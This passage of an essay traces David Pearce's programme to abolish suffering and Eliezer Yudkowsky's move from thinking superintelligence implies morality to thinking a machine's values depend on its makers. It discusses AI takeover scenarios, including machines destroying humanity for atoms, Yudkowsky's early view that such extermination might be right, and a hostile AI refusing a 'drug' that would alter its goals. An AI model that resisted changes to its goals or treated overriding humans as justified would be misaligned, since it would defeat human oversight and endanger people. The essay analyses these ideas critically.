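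### Electrodes, drugs and genes

In 2007 Pearce restated his programme in *The Abolitionist Project*, a talk he gave at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford, and at a charity conference on happiness. The talk has three parts, on why abolition is technically feasible, why it should happen and why it will.

In the first part he compares wireheading, designer drugs and genetic engineering, in order of how likely people are to accept them, which is nearly the reverse of how easy they are to implement. He told Vallinder that wireheading is the easiest option and the least politically credible.

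Pearce has some sympathy for wireheading, since he thinks it harms nobody else, uses few resources and banishes both physical and psychological pain. But wireheads would take no interest in children or their surroundings. He argues that an intelligent mind could instead be guided by degrees of misery, as in some people with lifelong depression, by our usual mixture of pain and pleasure, or by gradients of bliss, and that we may as well choose the last.

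Pearce then wonders whether he has dismissed wireheading too quickly. In the far future, computers and robots might do everything unpleasant or dull while people enjoyed uniform bliss. This would end suffering only if the machines did not suffer. He thinks they need not, and he doubts that conventional computers will ever be conscious in any interesting way. Even so, he considers it more prudent to aim for "both superhappiness and superintelligence" until we understand the implications of what we are doing. He wants intelligence as a precaution, because people in uniform bliss would be badly placed to notice a mistake.

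In 1995 Pearce had blamed nicotine's speed for making it addictive, but now he points out that smokers settle on a preferred level and do not keep raising the dose, as he thinks users of a good drug would. He also asks why a society that accepts alcohol, which makes people "temporarily happy and stupid", should object to drugs that would make them permanently happier and smarter. He expects drugs to remain useful for fine, reversible adjustments even after genetic engineering has raised everyone's set-point.

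The genetic option would give children extra copies of the genes behind an unusually happy temperament. Pearce answers three objections to it:

- It might make everyone alike. He replies that happier people tend to explore more and to find more things rewarding than depressed people do, so they are less likely to get stuck in a rut.
- It would be a gigantic experiment on children. He agrees, but says that all sexual reproduction is an experiment, since parents shuffle their genes and hope for the best.
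- Only the rich would benefit. He replies that new technologies spread ever faster, with radio taking 50 years to reach the whole world, television 20, and mobile phones much less.

The third reply is weak. Renstrom (2018), in *It's the end of the world as we know it*, objects that the abolitionist programme would cost trillions and that only wealthy people would get the treatments. "Only" may be too strong, because medical techniques do become cheaper. But a phone is mass-produced and can be used straight away, whereas choosing a child's genes requires a fertility clinic, trained staff and a woman willing to go through the procedure. Vaccines would have been a better comparison, and even they have needed decades of public money to reach poor countries.

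### The prediction about parents

Pearce acknowledges that a feasible project may never happen, and gives the example of building a thousand-metre cube of cheddar cheese. He expects the abolitionist project to happen mainly because he thinks parents will soon be able to choose their children's genes.

He asks his listeners to imagine a dial that sets a future child's hedonic set-point. Most of them would turn it up. Happy children are more fun to raise, and parents in most cultures say they want their children to be happy, which he thinks is sincere. As more parents make this choice, genes that predispose people to depression and anxiety become rarer, even if none of the parents believe in abolitionism.

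Pearce admits that the argument is neither rigorous nor decisive. If people stop ageing, governments may have to restrict births, and parents' free choices would then count for less. But he finds it hard to imagine any authority deliberately creating children prone to depression.

Parents who want a happy child do not necessarily want one who cannot suffer. Pearce told Vallinder about variants of the gene SCN9A, some of which make people unusually sensitive to pain while others remove the ability to feel it. He expects parents to choose low sensitivity until implants can replace pain as a warning. That is sensible, since a toddler who felt no pain would be in constant danger. But parental choice would then only reduce physical pain, and abolishing it would depend on a device that does not exist.

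Pearce's co-founder, Bostrom, raises the other difficulty in the FAQ. He defends the right of parents to choose but thinks inherited genetic changes are unlikely ever to have a large impact on the world. He estimates that developing the techniques, applying them widely and waiting for the children to grow up would take at least 40 or 50 years. By then, he expects adults to have more powerful ways to change themselves, through medical nanotechnology, AI, the transfer of minds to computers, or gene therapy that works on grown bodies. If he is right, a superintelligent machine may well provide the means of ending suffering, and its goals will matter more than the wishes of parents.

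Pearce (2026) concedes that the talk showed "perhaps excessive confidence in the pace of civilizational change", though he considers its argument stronger than ever. His 2007 forecast about parents was for the next few decades, so it has not yet failed.

### The hand on the hot stove

In the moral part of the talk, Pearce tries to appeal to almost everyone, whereas the manifesto's ethical argument depended on negative utilitarianism. For ordinary utilitarians, he describes the project as "Bentham plus biotechnology", after Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. He notes that Buddhists already want to end suffering. For Christians and Muslims, he argues that an infinitely merciful God would hardly be less generous than the humans who thought of the idea. He also argues that people who value many different things would still drop all of them to deal with a bad enough toothache.

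That leaves the sceptic who thinks that values are matters of opinion and that no "ought" follows from an "is". Pearce's reply to this person takes only a few sentences, and runs roughly as follows:

1. If my hand is on a hot stove, my agony moves me to withdraw it, whether or not I can prove that I ought to.
2. Science gives no special status to me, or to here and now. The impression that I am special is an illusion that evolution produced because it helped genes to spread.
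3. So if it is wrong for me to be in agony, "it is wrong for anyone, anywhere".

The conclusion is conditional, and the sceptic can reject the condition. The first step shows that agony moves people to act, not that it is wrong. Cravings also move people to act, but a smoker's craving doesn't prove that he ought to smoke. Pearce would say that agony is different because its badness is part of how it feels, which is the theory of value he had defended in 1995. That theory is a good reason to accept the first half of the argument, but the argument gives no new reason to people who don't accept the theory.

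The second step is more persuasive. Someone who thinks their own pain is bad, and not merely unwelcome to them, would struggle to explain why a stranger's similar pain is not. But science does not establish whether anyone's pain matters either, so a thorough sceptic could treat everyone alike by concluding that nobody's pain matters.

Even if the argument is sound, it does not show that whoever understands it will act on it. My own agony makes me pull my hand off a hot stove, but I may leave you in agony even if I agree that your pain is just as bad as mine. Pearce makes the same point about animals when he says that people go on eating factory-farmed meat although pigs can suffer as much as toddlers. A machine that had never felt pain would lack even the experience the argument starts from. In 2007 this was not a problem for Pearce, because he used the hot stove to argue that suffering should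 end and had other grounds for predicting that it will. It mattered more once he began to write about AI.

### Eggs and oceans

Parental choice does not help wild animals, so Pearce's prediction extends to them only if humans act on their behalf. He tries to assume as little human kindness as possible, an assumption he calls the Principle of Weak Benevolence and illustrates with eggs. If battery eggs are a penny cheaper than free-range ones, most people buy the free-range eggs. If the difference is 20 pence, sales of free-range eggs fall sharply. He concludes that people will abolish even the most remote suffering if the sacrifice is trivial, which he admits is "a big if".

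Computers are supposed to make it easy to redesign nature to help wild animals. In *The Genomic Bodhisattva* (H+ Magazine, 2009), Pearce said he could not see how to help animals in the wild until he read *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology. At the time he assumed that redesigning nature would take thousands of years, but he came to think a few centuries might be enough if technological progress accelerates as the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts. In the 2007 talk, he says that re-engineering the oceans is impossible now, will be feasible but challenging in a few decades, and will eventually be easy.

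Computing power thus makes the good choice more likely by making it easier, even if people stay as selfish as they are. Pearce said in 2009 that suffering will end because technology will make ending it "trivially easy, not because we all become angels". He was not entirely consistent, since in the same interview he said that perhaps the strongest reason to expect abolition was that we are becoming more complicit in suffering and slowly getting better at understanding other creatures. In the talk, he also says that greater intelligence brings a greater capacity for empathy, but his prediction does not depend on this.

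The egg example supports his assumption about people who are indifferent, but it is weaker evidence about people who object. Many conservationists value wild nature as it is and would oppose turning lions into vegetarians even if it cost nothing. Weak benevolence can overcome laziness, but it may not be enough to win a political argument against people who think the project is wrong.

### The caveat about superintelligence

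Early in the talk, Pearce supposes that people get everything "traditional futurists" hope for, including eternal youth, superintelligence, immersive virtual reality and molecular nanotechnology. He sees "no evidence" that they would be much happier on average than hunter-gatherers unless their reward pathways were also enriched. They would still be liable to sadness, jealousy and anxiety, and sometimes to terrible suffering. Pearce still held this view in 2011, when he gave Vallinder almost the same list and the same warning.

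In this passage, Pearce treats superintelligence as something people have, like youth or money. He seems to be thinking of enhanced humans, although his point would also apply to people with a superintelligent machine working for them.

His evidence is better for some items on the list than for others. The research on set-points makes it reasonable to doubt that unlimited wealth would make people much happier. Nobody has ever been superintelligent, so there could hardly be evidence about whether superintelligence would. Becoming superintelligent would also require changing the brain, and a big enough change might well raise or lower the set-point itself.

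Bostrom's remark about boredom suggests another reply to Pearce. A world with superintelligence would surely also have the means to adjust the reward pathways, so the combination Pearce imagines is unlikely to occur. Pearce can accept this, since he says only that superintelligence would not be enough on its own. A civilisation that could raise everyone's set-point might still decide not to.

The passage is consistent with the claim that superintelligence is a means of ending suffering, and makes that claim more specific. On this account, suffering would be abolished by changing the brain's reward system, and superintelligence is useful to the extent that it helps make that change.

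The passage weakens one reason for optimism about our descendants, though it does not show what they will choose. If people could be superintelligent and still be as jealous and anxious as we are, we cannot assume their intelligence would make them kind. The talk as a whole still supports the choice claim, but for reasons that apply to people of ordinary intelligence. Pearce expects parents to want happy children, and consumers to prefer kindness to cruelty when both are cheap.

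Pearce's argument about hedonic set-points is most damaging to the claim that superintelligence would end suffering. If he is right, an artificial superintelligence could cure diseases, abolish poverty and stop ageing without changing anyone's set-point, so suffering would not end as a by-product. The machine would have to set out to end it. This does not refute the claim, because a machine might come to care about suffering whatever its makers had intended. But that would require intelligence to supply the aim as well as the means, and in 2007 Pearce did not argue that it would.

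## Eliezer Yudkowsky's early agreement and later rejection

Eliezer Yudkowsky told David Pearce during a 2013 argument on LessWrong that he "used to be a Pearcean." By then Yudkowsky had spent a decade warning that a superintelligent machine could kill everyone. He recalled reading Pearce's web pages on the brain chemistry of motivation at 16, and growing up feeling a duty to become as intelligent and happy as possible, as soon as possible. He had once felt, as he thought Pearce still did, that any mind that understood happiness would have to want it. He said he definitely rejected that view in 2003.

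Yudkowsky says he remembers those years poorly, but he wrote a lot online at the time and much of it survives. He turned 16 in September 1995, the year of Pearce's manifesto, so the age is plausible. The old texts confirm most of the rest, except that in the late 1990s he was much more confident than Pearce that a superintelligent machine would find the right values unaided. He was also much less sure than Pearce that those values would include ending suffering.

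### Intelligence as the source of morality

Yudkowsky took the idea of the singularity from Vernor Vinge. In a 1998 post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life after reading one sentence in a book by Vinge. A few months after reading it, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay in a mailing-list post headed *Sites*, describing it as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after their arrival. He offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. The announcement does not mention suffering. Yudkowsky was optimistic about intelligence in general. He argued in the essay that problems seem hard only to minds that are not smart enough, and that a much smarter mind would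 find the answers obvious.

Yudkowsky later explained why he had thought morality was one of those problems. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), one of a series of posts about his past mistakes, he recalled his parents telling him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence. He decided that people who said this were in denial. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to construct his own code of ethics, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about when cooperating is in one's interest, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality". But a chimpanzee's inability to follow a moral argument is no evidence that a mind able to follow one will do what it recommends.

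In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, from the same series, Yudkowsky reconstructed the more elaborate argument he had used in 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes are better than others, or every outcome has a value of zero.
2. If every outcome has a value of zero, it makes no difference what anyone does, so that possibility should not affect our decisions.
3. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though we do not know what it is.
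4. Humans are still arguing about the meaning of life, so the question is probably too hard for them.
5. A superintelligence could answer it, so we should build one.

The second step is to compare the expected values of actions. If *p* is the probability that life has a meaning, an action's expected value is *p* times its value if life has a meaning, plus (1 − *p*) times zero, its value if life has none. Changing *p* multiplies every action's expected value by the same factor, so the best action stays the best unless *p* is zero.

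Yudkowsky also argued that if the machine wiped out humanity, either that would be the right thing to do, or there was no right thing to do and critics had no grounds for complaint. He had left out the possibility that wiping out humanity would be wrong and the machine would do it anyway. He later thought he had missed this because he imagined "should" as an "abstract essence of compellingness", so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it.

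Yudkowsky came closest to Pearce's view in 1997, when he considered the qualia of pleasure (how pleasure feels) one of the best candidates for something intrinsically desirable. He therefore suspected that solving the problem of morality would also require solving the problem of consciousness. Pearce had likewise argued in 1995 that value is a quality of certain experiences.

### What he wrote in 1998 and 1999

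Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that he had reconstructed the argument from memory and could not bear to reread his old work. But *Singularity Analysis* (1998) supports his account. In it, he dismissed the possibility that life is meaningless, on the grounds that this possibility "cancels out" of decisions about where to put one's effort. He also called the qualia of pleasure "probably the most plausible candidate" for an objective goal.

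He also explained why he thought the makers' goals would not last. A superintelligence would keep rewriting itself, and at each stage its goals would have to fit with everything else it knew. This would reinforce goals that had a rational justification, while an arbitrary goal that faded out once would never come back. He gave an 85% chance that there is a point beyond which the rational goals are certain to win, at least in machines that humans could design. He rated the possibility that superintelligences might keep arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that humans had programmed into them, as "very slightly plausible", the same rating he gave to the idea that machines would grind us up for atoms but our immortal souls would survive.

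Yudkowsky accepted that the designers' goals would be irrelevant to what a superintelligence did, but he did not predict that it would end suffering. He wrote that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" what the objective goal might be. He thought that what happened to humans would depend on whether the machines needed our atoms, whether they thought us valuable, and whether they would upgrade us by force. He admitted that when he had previously said superintelligences would be ethical, he had not realised that the ultimate good might involve "rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms".

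A year later, Yudkowsky (1999) was just as open about this in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, where he wrote that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors". He added that we might live to see the ultimate ends of existence, whatever they were.

Nick Bostrom had already objected on the Extropians mailing list in December 1998, pointing out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but might not act accordingly. He therefore wanted its makers to build in strong moral drives and a great concern for human survival. He published much of this argument as the orthogonality thesis 14 years later.

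Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that making a machine value human survival would require a definition of "human", and that if the definition was too rigid, the machine might force people to live forever and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. He thought that any errors in the original values would either cancel out as the machine improved itself or grow until the result was worse than death. The makers should therefore program the machine to look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of answers. He even thought that making sure the machine was kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

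Yudkowsky never gave up the fear behind this reply, which is close to the Institute's later warning that getting a machine's goals nearly right could still be disastrous. But he stopped believing that he had a safe alternative. "Look for the correct answers" is also a goal that somebody has to program, and the programmer must specify what makes an answer correct.

### Doubts and precautions, 2000 to 2004

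Yudkowsky wrote most about suffering in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000, revised 2001). He listed child abuse, cruelty, pain, torture and much else, and said he was working to stop "All of it. Permanently." He added that he could not promise success. His goal was at least as ambitious as Pearce's programme, and broader, since the list also included death, illiteracy and stupidity.

Yudkowsky was less confident by then that a superintelligence would share the ambition. He recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical" and still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would resemble kindness or love. He thought superintelligences might break us up for our atoms, and might be right to do so. Building one might still be a worthy goal, he thought, even if he knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, because dying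 to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky treated benevolence as something designers have to build into a machine. A well-designed machine might end suffering, but people could no longer count on intelligence alone to do it. By his own later account, he still saw this work as a precaution. He reasoned that designers should choose a design they know will be benevolent over one they are unsure about. He did not yet think he knew whether a superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips.

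Yudkowsky had lost that uncertainty by the time he wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He defined friendliness there as the objective, or "thing-we're-trying-to-do", and apologised for still using the word "superintelligence". He thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He proposed that the machine work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act on that. It would look for this answer only because its makers had told it to, and it would not abolish suffering unless better-informed people would want that.

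### Why he changed his mind

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a post from September 2008, Yudkowsky traced the change to a science fiction story that he never finished. In 2002 he had been writing about how natural selection, which cannot look ahead, produced human minds, which can. For the story he invented a physical effect that forced a particular outcome, along with whatever had to happen first. The effect did not think or evolve, but he decided that, like human intelligence and natural selection, it "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

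Yudkowsky had been picturing intelligence as a mind that wants things, which made it natural to suppose that a wiser mind would want better things. He now thought of a superintelligence as a mechanism with two main parts, a model that predicts the outcomes of actions and a utility function that scores those outcomes. Improving the model makes the machine better at bringing about high-scoring outcomes, but it doesn't change how outcomes are scored. If engineers replaced the utility function, the same machine would bring about different outcomes.

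Yudkowsky then realized that his 1997 design would have killed everyone for nothing. He thought it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, presumably because a machine still looking for its goal can always use more resources.

He also needed to explain why his old view had been so convincing. In 2013 he suggested that when something makes us happy, the brain represents it as a thing to pursue, and we mistake this for a property of happiness itself. When we imagine another mind that fully understands happiness, we do the imagining with our own brains, so we imagine that it feels the same pull. His argument can be put in four steps:

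1. Whether a fact moves a mind to act depends on how that mind works.
2. For any fact, it is possible to build a mind that knows the fact and is not moved by it.
3. So no fact compels every possible mind, and that includes the fact that suffering is bad.
4. A superintelligence may therefore understand suffering and do nothing about it, unless its makers give it values that make it care.

A critic should attack the second step. If nobody can fully know what agony is like without feeling it, and nobody can feel it without wanting it to stop, then engineers cannot build a mind that knows all about agony and is indifferent to it. Pearce made roughly this argument when he and Yudkowsky debated paperclip maximisers in 2013.

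Roko, a commenter on the 2008 post, raised a different objection. He pointed out that many minds, including his own, do not maximise a fixed utility function, and that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to end up doing so. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not work this way, but thought the insight still stood. He was right as far as refuting the claim about machines goes, since that takes only one possible machine that understands suffering and ignores it. But Roko's point is a good reason not to assume that every real AI will be such a machine.

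Yudkowsky still thought that suffering mattered and that a universe full of happiness was objectively better than one full of paperclips. But he denied that every mind would care which was better.

The date of 2003 is roughly right. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky asked how he had missed something so obvious for six years, and six years from 1997 is 2003. He also says on his website that he considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". But he admitted in the same post that he wasn't sure what year things had happened, and another commenter thought most of the change came about a year earlier, recalling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. These accounts are compatible if the change was gradual. By 2001 he had stopped relying on a superintelligence to be good regardless of its design, and around 2003 he became certain that it might not be good.

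### A second change of mind

Yudkowsky also decided that he did not want to be extremely happy all the time. He told Pearce that he had accepted such happiness as a "dutiful obligation" when he was young, but that he asked himself whether he wanted it once he understood that nothing built into the universe required it of him.

Whether suffering should be abolished is a separate question from whether a superintelligence would find the right values. Someone could agree that a machine needs to be given its values and want to give it the goal of abolishing suffering, while another person could expect every superintelligence to abolish suffering and be dismayed by that.

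Yudkowsky's older writings complicate the order of events he remembered, because they show that he was unenthusiastic about bliss before he abandoned his old view of morality. In the *Principles*, he said that he wanted endless growth and hoped for more than freedom from pain or "a sterile round of endless physical pleasures". In *Singularity Fun Theory*, in January 2002, he listed the question of whether "blissing out" is the highest form of existence among the anxieties he hoped to put to rest. Pearce could have agreed with much of this, since he did not want people to live like wireheads either.

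But the *Principles* also contain a likely explanation. Yudkowsky wrote there that he refused to hope for any future that went against the ultimate good, and that he would choose the future he described if there turned out to be no ultimate good. He already preferred that future, but thought he should set his preference aside if it conflicted with an objective morality. When he stopped believing that such a morality would bind every mind, he no longer felt obliged to do that.

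### The Superhappies

Yudkowsky told Pearce that the Superhappies, an alien species in his story "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), originated in his own earlier Pearcean views. In the story, a human starship meets two kinds of aliens. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* describes the first as crystalline, insect-like creatures that eat their own children, who are conscious and suffer. These aliens have thought about the practice and still regard it as central to being good. The humans are appalled and want to stop them.

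The Superhappies live without pain, and human pain appals them much as the eating of children appals the humans. They propose to change humans so that they no longer suffer, and to adopt some of the other species' values in return. Yudkowsky wrote one ending in which humanity accepts and another, which he labelled the true ending, in which the crew destroys a star to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity, killing billions of people.

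The Superhappies are a fictional example of advanced minds that choose to abolish suffering, but the advanced minds in the story do not all converge on that choice. The child-eating aliens can also travel through space, and their intelligence has not made them any kinder. The story is more troubling for readers who would use force to save the alien children, because they need to explain why the Superhappies may not use force to save human children. They could answer that human adults can consent to a life with some pain, but neither human nor alien children have consented to one.

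In 2013 another commenter suggested that the Lord Pilot, a human crew member who opposes the Superhappies, doesn't know what he is missing. On this reading, anyone who became superhappy would see at once that everyone else needed rescuing. That may be true, but such a change of mind is weak evidence that the Superhappies are right. Gandhi would also approve of killing after taking the pill that made him want to kill people. Yudkowsky thought that the two sides just wanted different things and that their conflict had nothing to do with theories of morality.

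Yudkowsky had a personal reason to side with the crew. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to do things on his behalf. He also wrote that people are happier when they steer their own lives. The Superhappies mean well, but they would not leave humans that choice.

### The case for keeping some pain

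Yudkowsky made the case in his own voice a few weeks earlier, in *Serious Stories* (2009). He begins with a problem for writers, which is that stories need conflict and pain, so a world without pain would contain no stories worth reading. If we would not want to read about such a world, perhaps we would not want to live in it either, which would mean that every good life needs a little pain.

Yudkowsky does not think this argument is sound as it stands. A good story differs from a good life, and people don't feel deprived when their lives lack a story's dangers, such as being shot at by assassins. Stories may need only striving, or a flaw in the human brain, which we could fix, may make readers dislike stories in which everything goes well. He suspects that tragedies move us partly because pain can be much more intense than pleasure. A novice can cause agony with a single kick, but even an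 expert would struggle to produce equally intense pleasure. If engineers could correct that imbalance, happy stories might be just as gripping.

Yudkowsky thinks Pearce is "very probably right about the feasibility part" of abolishing suffering. One worry is that if people never felt pain, mild pleasures would become the new agony. Yudkowsky replies that some people are born unable to feel pain, and he has never heard that they find a shortage of pleasure unbearable. They have to check themselves for cuts and burns, but he guesses that an urge to avoid damage could replace pain without hurting.

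Yudkowsky doubts whether we want to remove all pain. He suggests instead removing only the kind that "grinds down and destroys a mind", and making people strong enough to bear the rest. There would still be broken legs and broken hearts, but "no broken people". He calls this the path of courage, and prefers it mainly out of caution. He sees human nature as a balance of conflicting parts, and does not know how many large pieces engineers could remove before it collapsed into something much simpler, such as a mind that only maximises pleasure.

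He then questions his own preference, since he has not lived both ways and may just be afraid of a very different world. Children who grew up without cancer or slavery would not think the world had already changed enough, and might want to get rid of heartbreak next. He says he does not know whether there would be any point in delaying that last step.

This is a fairly good case for hesitating, at least for people who can decide for themselves. But the boundary between pain that destroys people and pain they can bear is vague, as a commenter complained at the time, and it would vary from person to person. The path of courage also has little to offer other animals. Yudkowsky's reasons for keeping heartbreak don't apply to the pain of a mouse in an owl's talons, which doesn't help the mouse grow as a person or contribute to a story that matters to it.

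### Pearce's answer

In the 2013 exchange, Pearce answered the worry about human nature by saying that raising someone's hedonic set-point can, in principle, leave most or all of their values and preferences intact. The person could even go on believing that "there are more important things in life than happiness". A novelist would still care about her novel and a father about his daughter, but both would feel much better on an average day. People could benefit without accepting Pearce's views on consciousness or anything else.

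Gradients of bliss are a good answer to the fear that people would turn into simple pleasure maximisers, since people would still care about many different things. The answer works less well for values about feelings. A widow might want to grieve for her husband and think she would wrong him by feeling wonderful at his funeral. With a high enough set-point, she could still believe his death was a terrible loss and feel less wonderful than usual, but she could not grieve in the way she wanted to.

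Yudkowsky accepted most of what Pearce said. They agreed that a future civilisation should contain very intelligent beings who are "pretty happy most of the time", but disagreed about whether it mattered for them to be extremely happy all the time. Yudkowsky granted that it might be possible to raise his set-point while keeping as much of him as possible intact, but asked why he should do it "if that's not what I want".

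Pearce does not need to persuade Yudkowsky, since abolitionists object only to involuntary suffering. But someone has to choose the next generation's hedonic set-point, and a child born with a low one might reasonably ask why her parents' attachment to tragedy mattered more than her comfort.

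## David Pearce's reply to the Singularity Institute, 2011 to 2012

In January 2011 Pearce told Vallinder that transhumanists meant very different things by "the singularity". The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted a "digital nirvana", while Yudkowsky had "dark forebodings" about AI that improves itself. Pearce expected neither outcome, and set out his view in a London talk that year and at greater length in a 2012 book chapter, where he argued that humans could become superintelligent themselves by editing their genes. He also thought the Institute was worrying about the wrong danger.

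### The danger from men

In his London talk *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce called the dominance behaviour of human males the greatest underlying risk to life on Earth. He blamed war, the oppression of other ethnic groups and species, and even low mood and social anxiety on men's competition for status. He had told Vallinder that it might even be the greatest risk to the transhumanist movement, which was mostly male.

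In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) wrote that the biggest underlying threat came from "conserving human nature in its present guise", and not from the Singularity Institute's concern, a program in somebody's basement that suddenly makes itself superintelligent. He pointed out that men killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century and that humanity spends well over a trillion dollars a year on weapons. In a short article from June 2012, *Is Humanity Accelerating Towards… Apocalypse?*, he feared that a nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions. He thought the least implausible way to prevent one was for states to transfer their monopoly of force to the United Nations, but he did not expect them to do so.

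The record of war is good evidence that men are dangerous, but it does not show that they are more dangerous than AI. Nobody had built a superintelligence, so there was no comparable record of the harm one might do. The Institute also feared an event that would leave no survivors, which no war has done. The two dangers also overlap, since men competing for status might rush to build a powerful machine before they knew how to control it.

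In his chapter, Pearce, himself a negative utilitarian, warned that idealists were more likely to wipe out humanity than misanthropes or unstable dictators. He gave the example of compassionate negative utilitarians who know how to use bioweapons or AI. This example complicates his thesis, because someone who destroys the world out of pity is hardly competing for status.

Pearce's remedy was to change human nature biologically, and he admitted that its biggest problem was how long it would take. He expected centuries of messy political compromises, and cataclysmic wars might come first. A remedy that takes centuries offers little protection if the danger comes from weapons that governments already own.

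### Human-friendly and sentience-friendly AI

The Institute wanted AI to be friendly to humans. In the London talk, Pearce asked whether that would "lock in" a bias in favour of our own species, and suggested aiming for "sentience-friendly" superintelligence, which would weigh the interests of every being that can feel. His example was Jain monks and nuns, who sweep the ground in front of them to avoid crushing insects. Posthumans might be as far above us as we are above insects, and he wanted them to take the same care.

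In the chapter he made a harsh comparison between a human-friendly superintelligence and an "Aryan-friendly" one. A machine built to help only humans might cure every human disease and still leave billions of animals in factory farms. If suffering matters because of how it feels, it is hard to justify building a machine that does nothing about most of it.

Humans might not do well under a sentience-friendly machine, however. Pearce found it hard to see how a kind superintelligence could wish to keep "omnivorous killer apes" like us around unchanged. In a later essay, *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), he asked whether a superintelligence with full empathy would view us more indulgently than we view people who murder children, given that a factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler.

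Pearce did not conclude that such a machine would kill us. In the talk, he compared humans to babies. Adults want babies to grow up, so in a sense they want to replace babies with adults, but that doesn't make them baby-killers. He suggested that posthumans might "uplift" us in a similar way.

The analogy works for people who would welcome the change, but less well for a forty-year-old woman who likes her life and says no. Unlike a baby, she has plans and can understand what she is refusing. Abolitionists say they object only to involuntary suffering, which suggests they should respect her refusal. But an impartial machine would also have to consider the pigs she will eat if she stays as she is. Sentience-friendliness alone does not determine whether the machine should overrule her, and the answer matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build it.

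### A "hug drug" for a hostile machine

Pearce then discussed in his talk how to disarm a hostile man, either by sending him on an ethics course or by giving him MDMA, which makes people feel trusting and affectionate. He thought the drug would work better in the short run, but he listed several drawbacks, among them that it soon wears off and that heavy users may become more irritable between doses. He also considered raising people's levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with trust. But people with more oxytocin might be easy to exploit, and the hormone can make people less friendly to outsiders because it strengthens loyalty to their own group.

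He asked whether the functional equivalent of such a drug could tame a potentially unfriendly superintelligent AI, and tentatively answered "Maybe", depending on how the AI worked. If it was a conventional program that followed explicit rules, an equivalent would probably not work, and the AI's friendliness would have to come from "inspired programming" by the people who built the first version. If it was more like a brain, with a network of simple units that learn from experience, the equivalent of permanently flooding it with oxytocin was more plausible. Even then, he thought it would probably be best to build in friendliness from the start. He left out the details, joking that the margin was too small.

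Pearce conceded a lot to the Institute in this answer. He agreed that, with conventional programs, the outcome depends on the programmers. He also proposed a treatment for brain-like machines, which they would need only if their intelligence had not made them kind. He was therefore not claiming that every superintelligent machine would end suffering regardless of what its makers wanted.

The treatment also has practical problems. Oxytocin affects humans as it does because our brains already have circuits for bonding with children and partners, so engineers would have to build something comparable for the machine's "drug" to act on. If the Institute was right that a machine will protect its existing goals, a hostile AI would refuse the drug, and its makers would have to administer it while the AI was still weak or before they switched it on.

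### How the biointelligence explosion would work

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce took Good's feedback loop and put humans in the machine's place. The chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the same Springer collection as Muehlhauser and Helm's. The process depends on people he calls biohackers, who edit their own genes:

1. A biohacker uses narrow AI, meaning software that is good at a limited range of tasks, to simulate the effects of a genetic change.
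2. She adjusts the change, runs the simulation again until she likes the result, and inserts the new genes into her own cells.
3. The change makes her more capable.
4. She uses her new abilities to design further changes, with the help of software that is also improving.

Only a few people would need to understand genetics in detail. Everyone else would use editing tools with simple interfaces, much as people use computers without knowing how to program them.

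Pearce gave the example of mice that the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues had given extra copies of the gene for a receptor called NR2B. The mice became better at learning but also more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might therefore add a version of the gene SCN9A that reduces pain. Each new edit may have side effects that need further edits, and Pearce expected "heavy-duty computer software" to help people keep track.

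Pearce expected suffering to disappear during the intelligence explosion. Once biohackers had mastered the brain's reward system, they could make unpleasant experience "physically impossible" by removing its molecular basis. Parents would meanwhile choose children with higher hedonic set-points and greater intelligence. Pearce thought the effects of these choices would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to build up, so the explosion would depend on adults editing themselves, which he expected later this century.

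The four steps don't make happiness the goal. A biohacker could improve her memory repeatedly without changing her set-point, and the mice show that intelligence and sensitivity to pain can rise together. Pearce answers that happiness is typically one of our goals, and that more intelligent people will pursue their goals more rationally. This gives the biohacker a reason to end her own suffering but not anyone else's, as Pearce acknowledged when he wrote that Genghis Khan "wasn't trying to spread universal bliss".

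Another difficulty is speed. Pearce explained that proper trials would take decades because humans live so long, and that they would be hard to interpret because everyone except identical twins is genetically unique. He also thought ethics committees would reject most of them. He expected biohackers to go ahead anyway and some of them to come to harm. But a biohacker needs to know whether one edit was safe before building on it. If that takes twenty years, so does each round of improvement, unless a simulation can give her a reliable answer sooner.

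### Why Pearce expected digital AI to stay narrow

Pearce began the chapter by granting that AI progresses quickly and genetic evolution slowly, but he still thought humans would drive the intelligence explosion. He expected faster computers to accelerate only one part of intelligence, the kind of rule-following and pattern-matching that IQ tests measure. He called this "autistic" intelligence, a misleading label because autistic people feel pain and can care deeply about others.

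His "full-spectrum superintelligence" would need five other abilities:

- It combines what it perceives into a unified picture of the world.
- It has a self.
- It understands other minds.
- It can tell what is important from what is trivial.
- It can explore and reason about unfamiliar states of consciousness.

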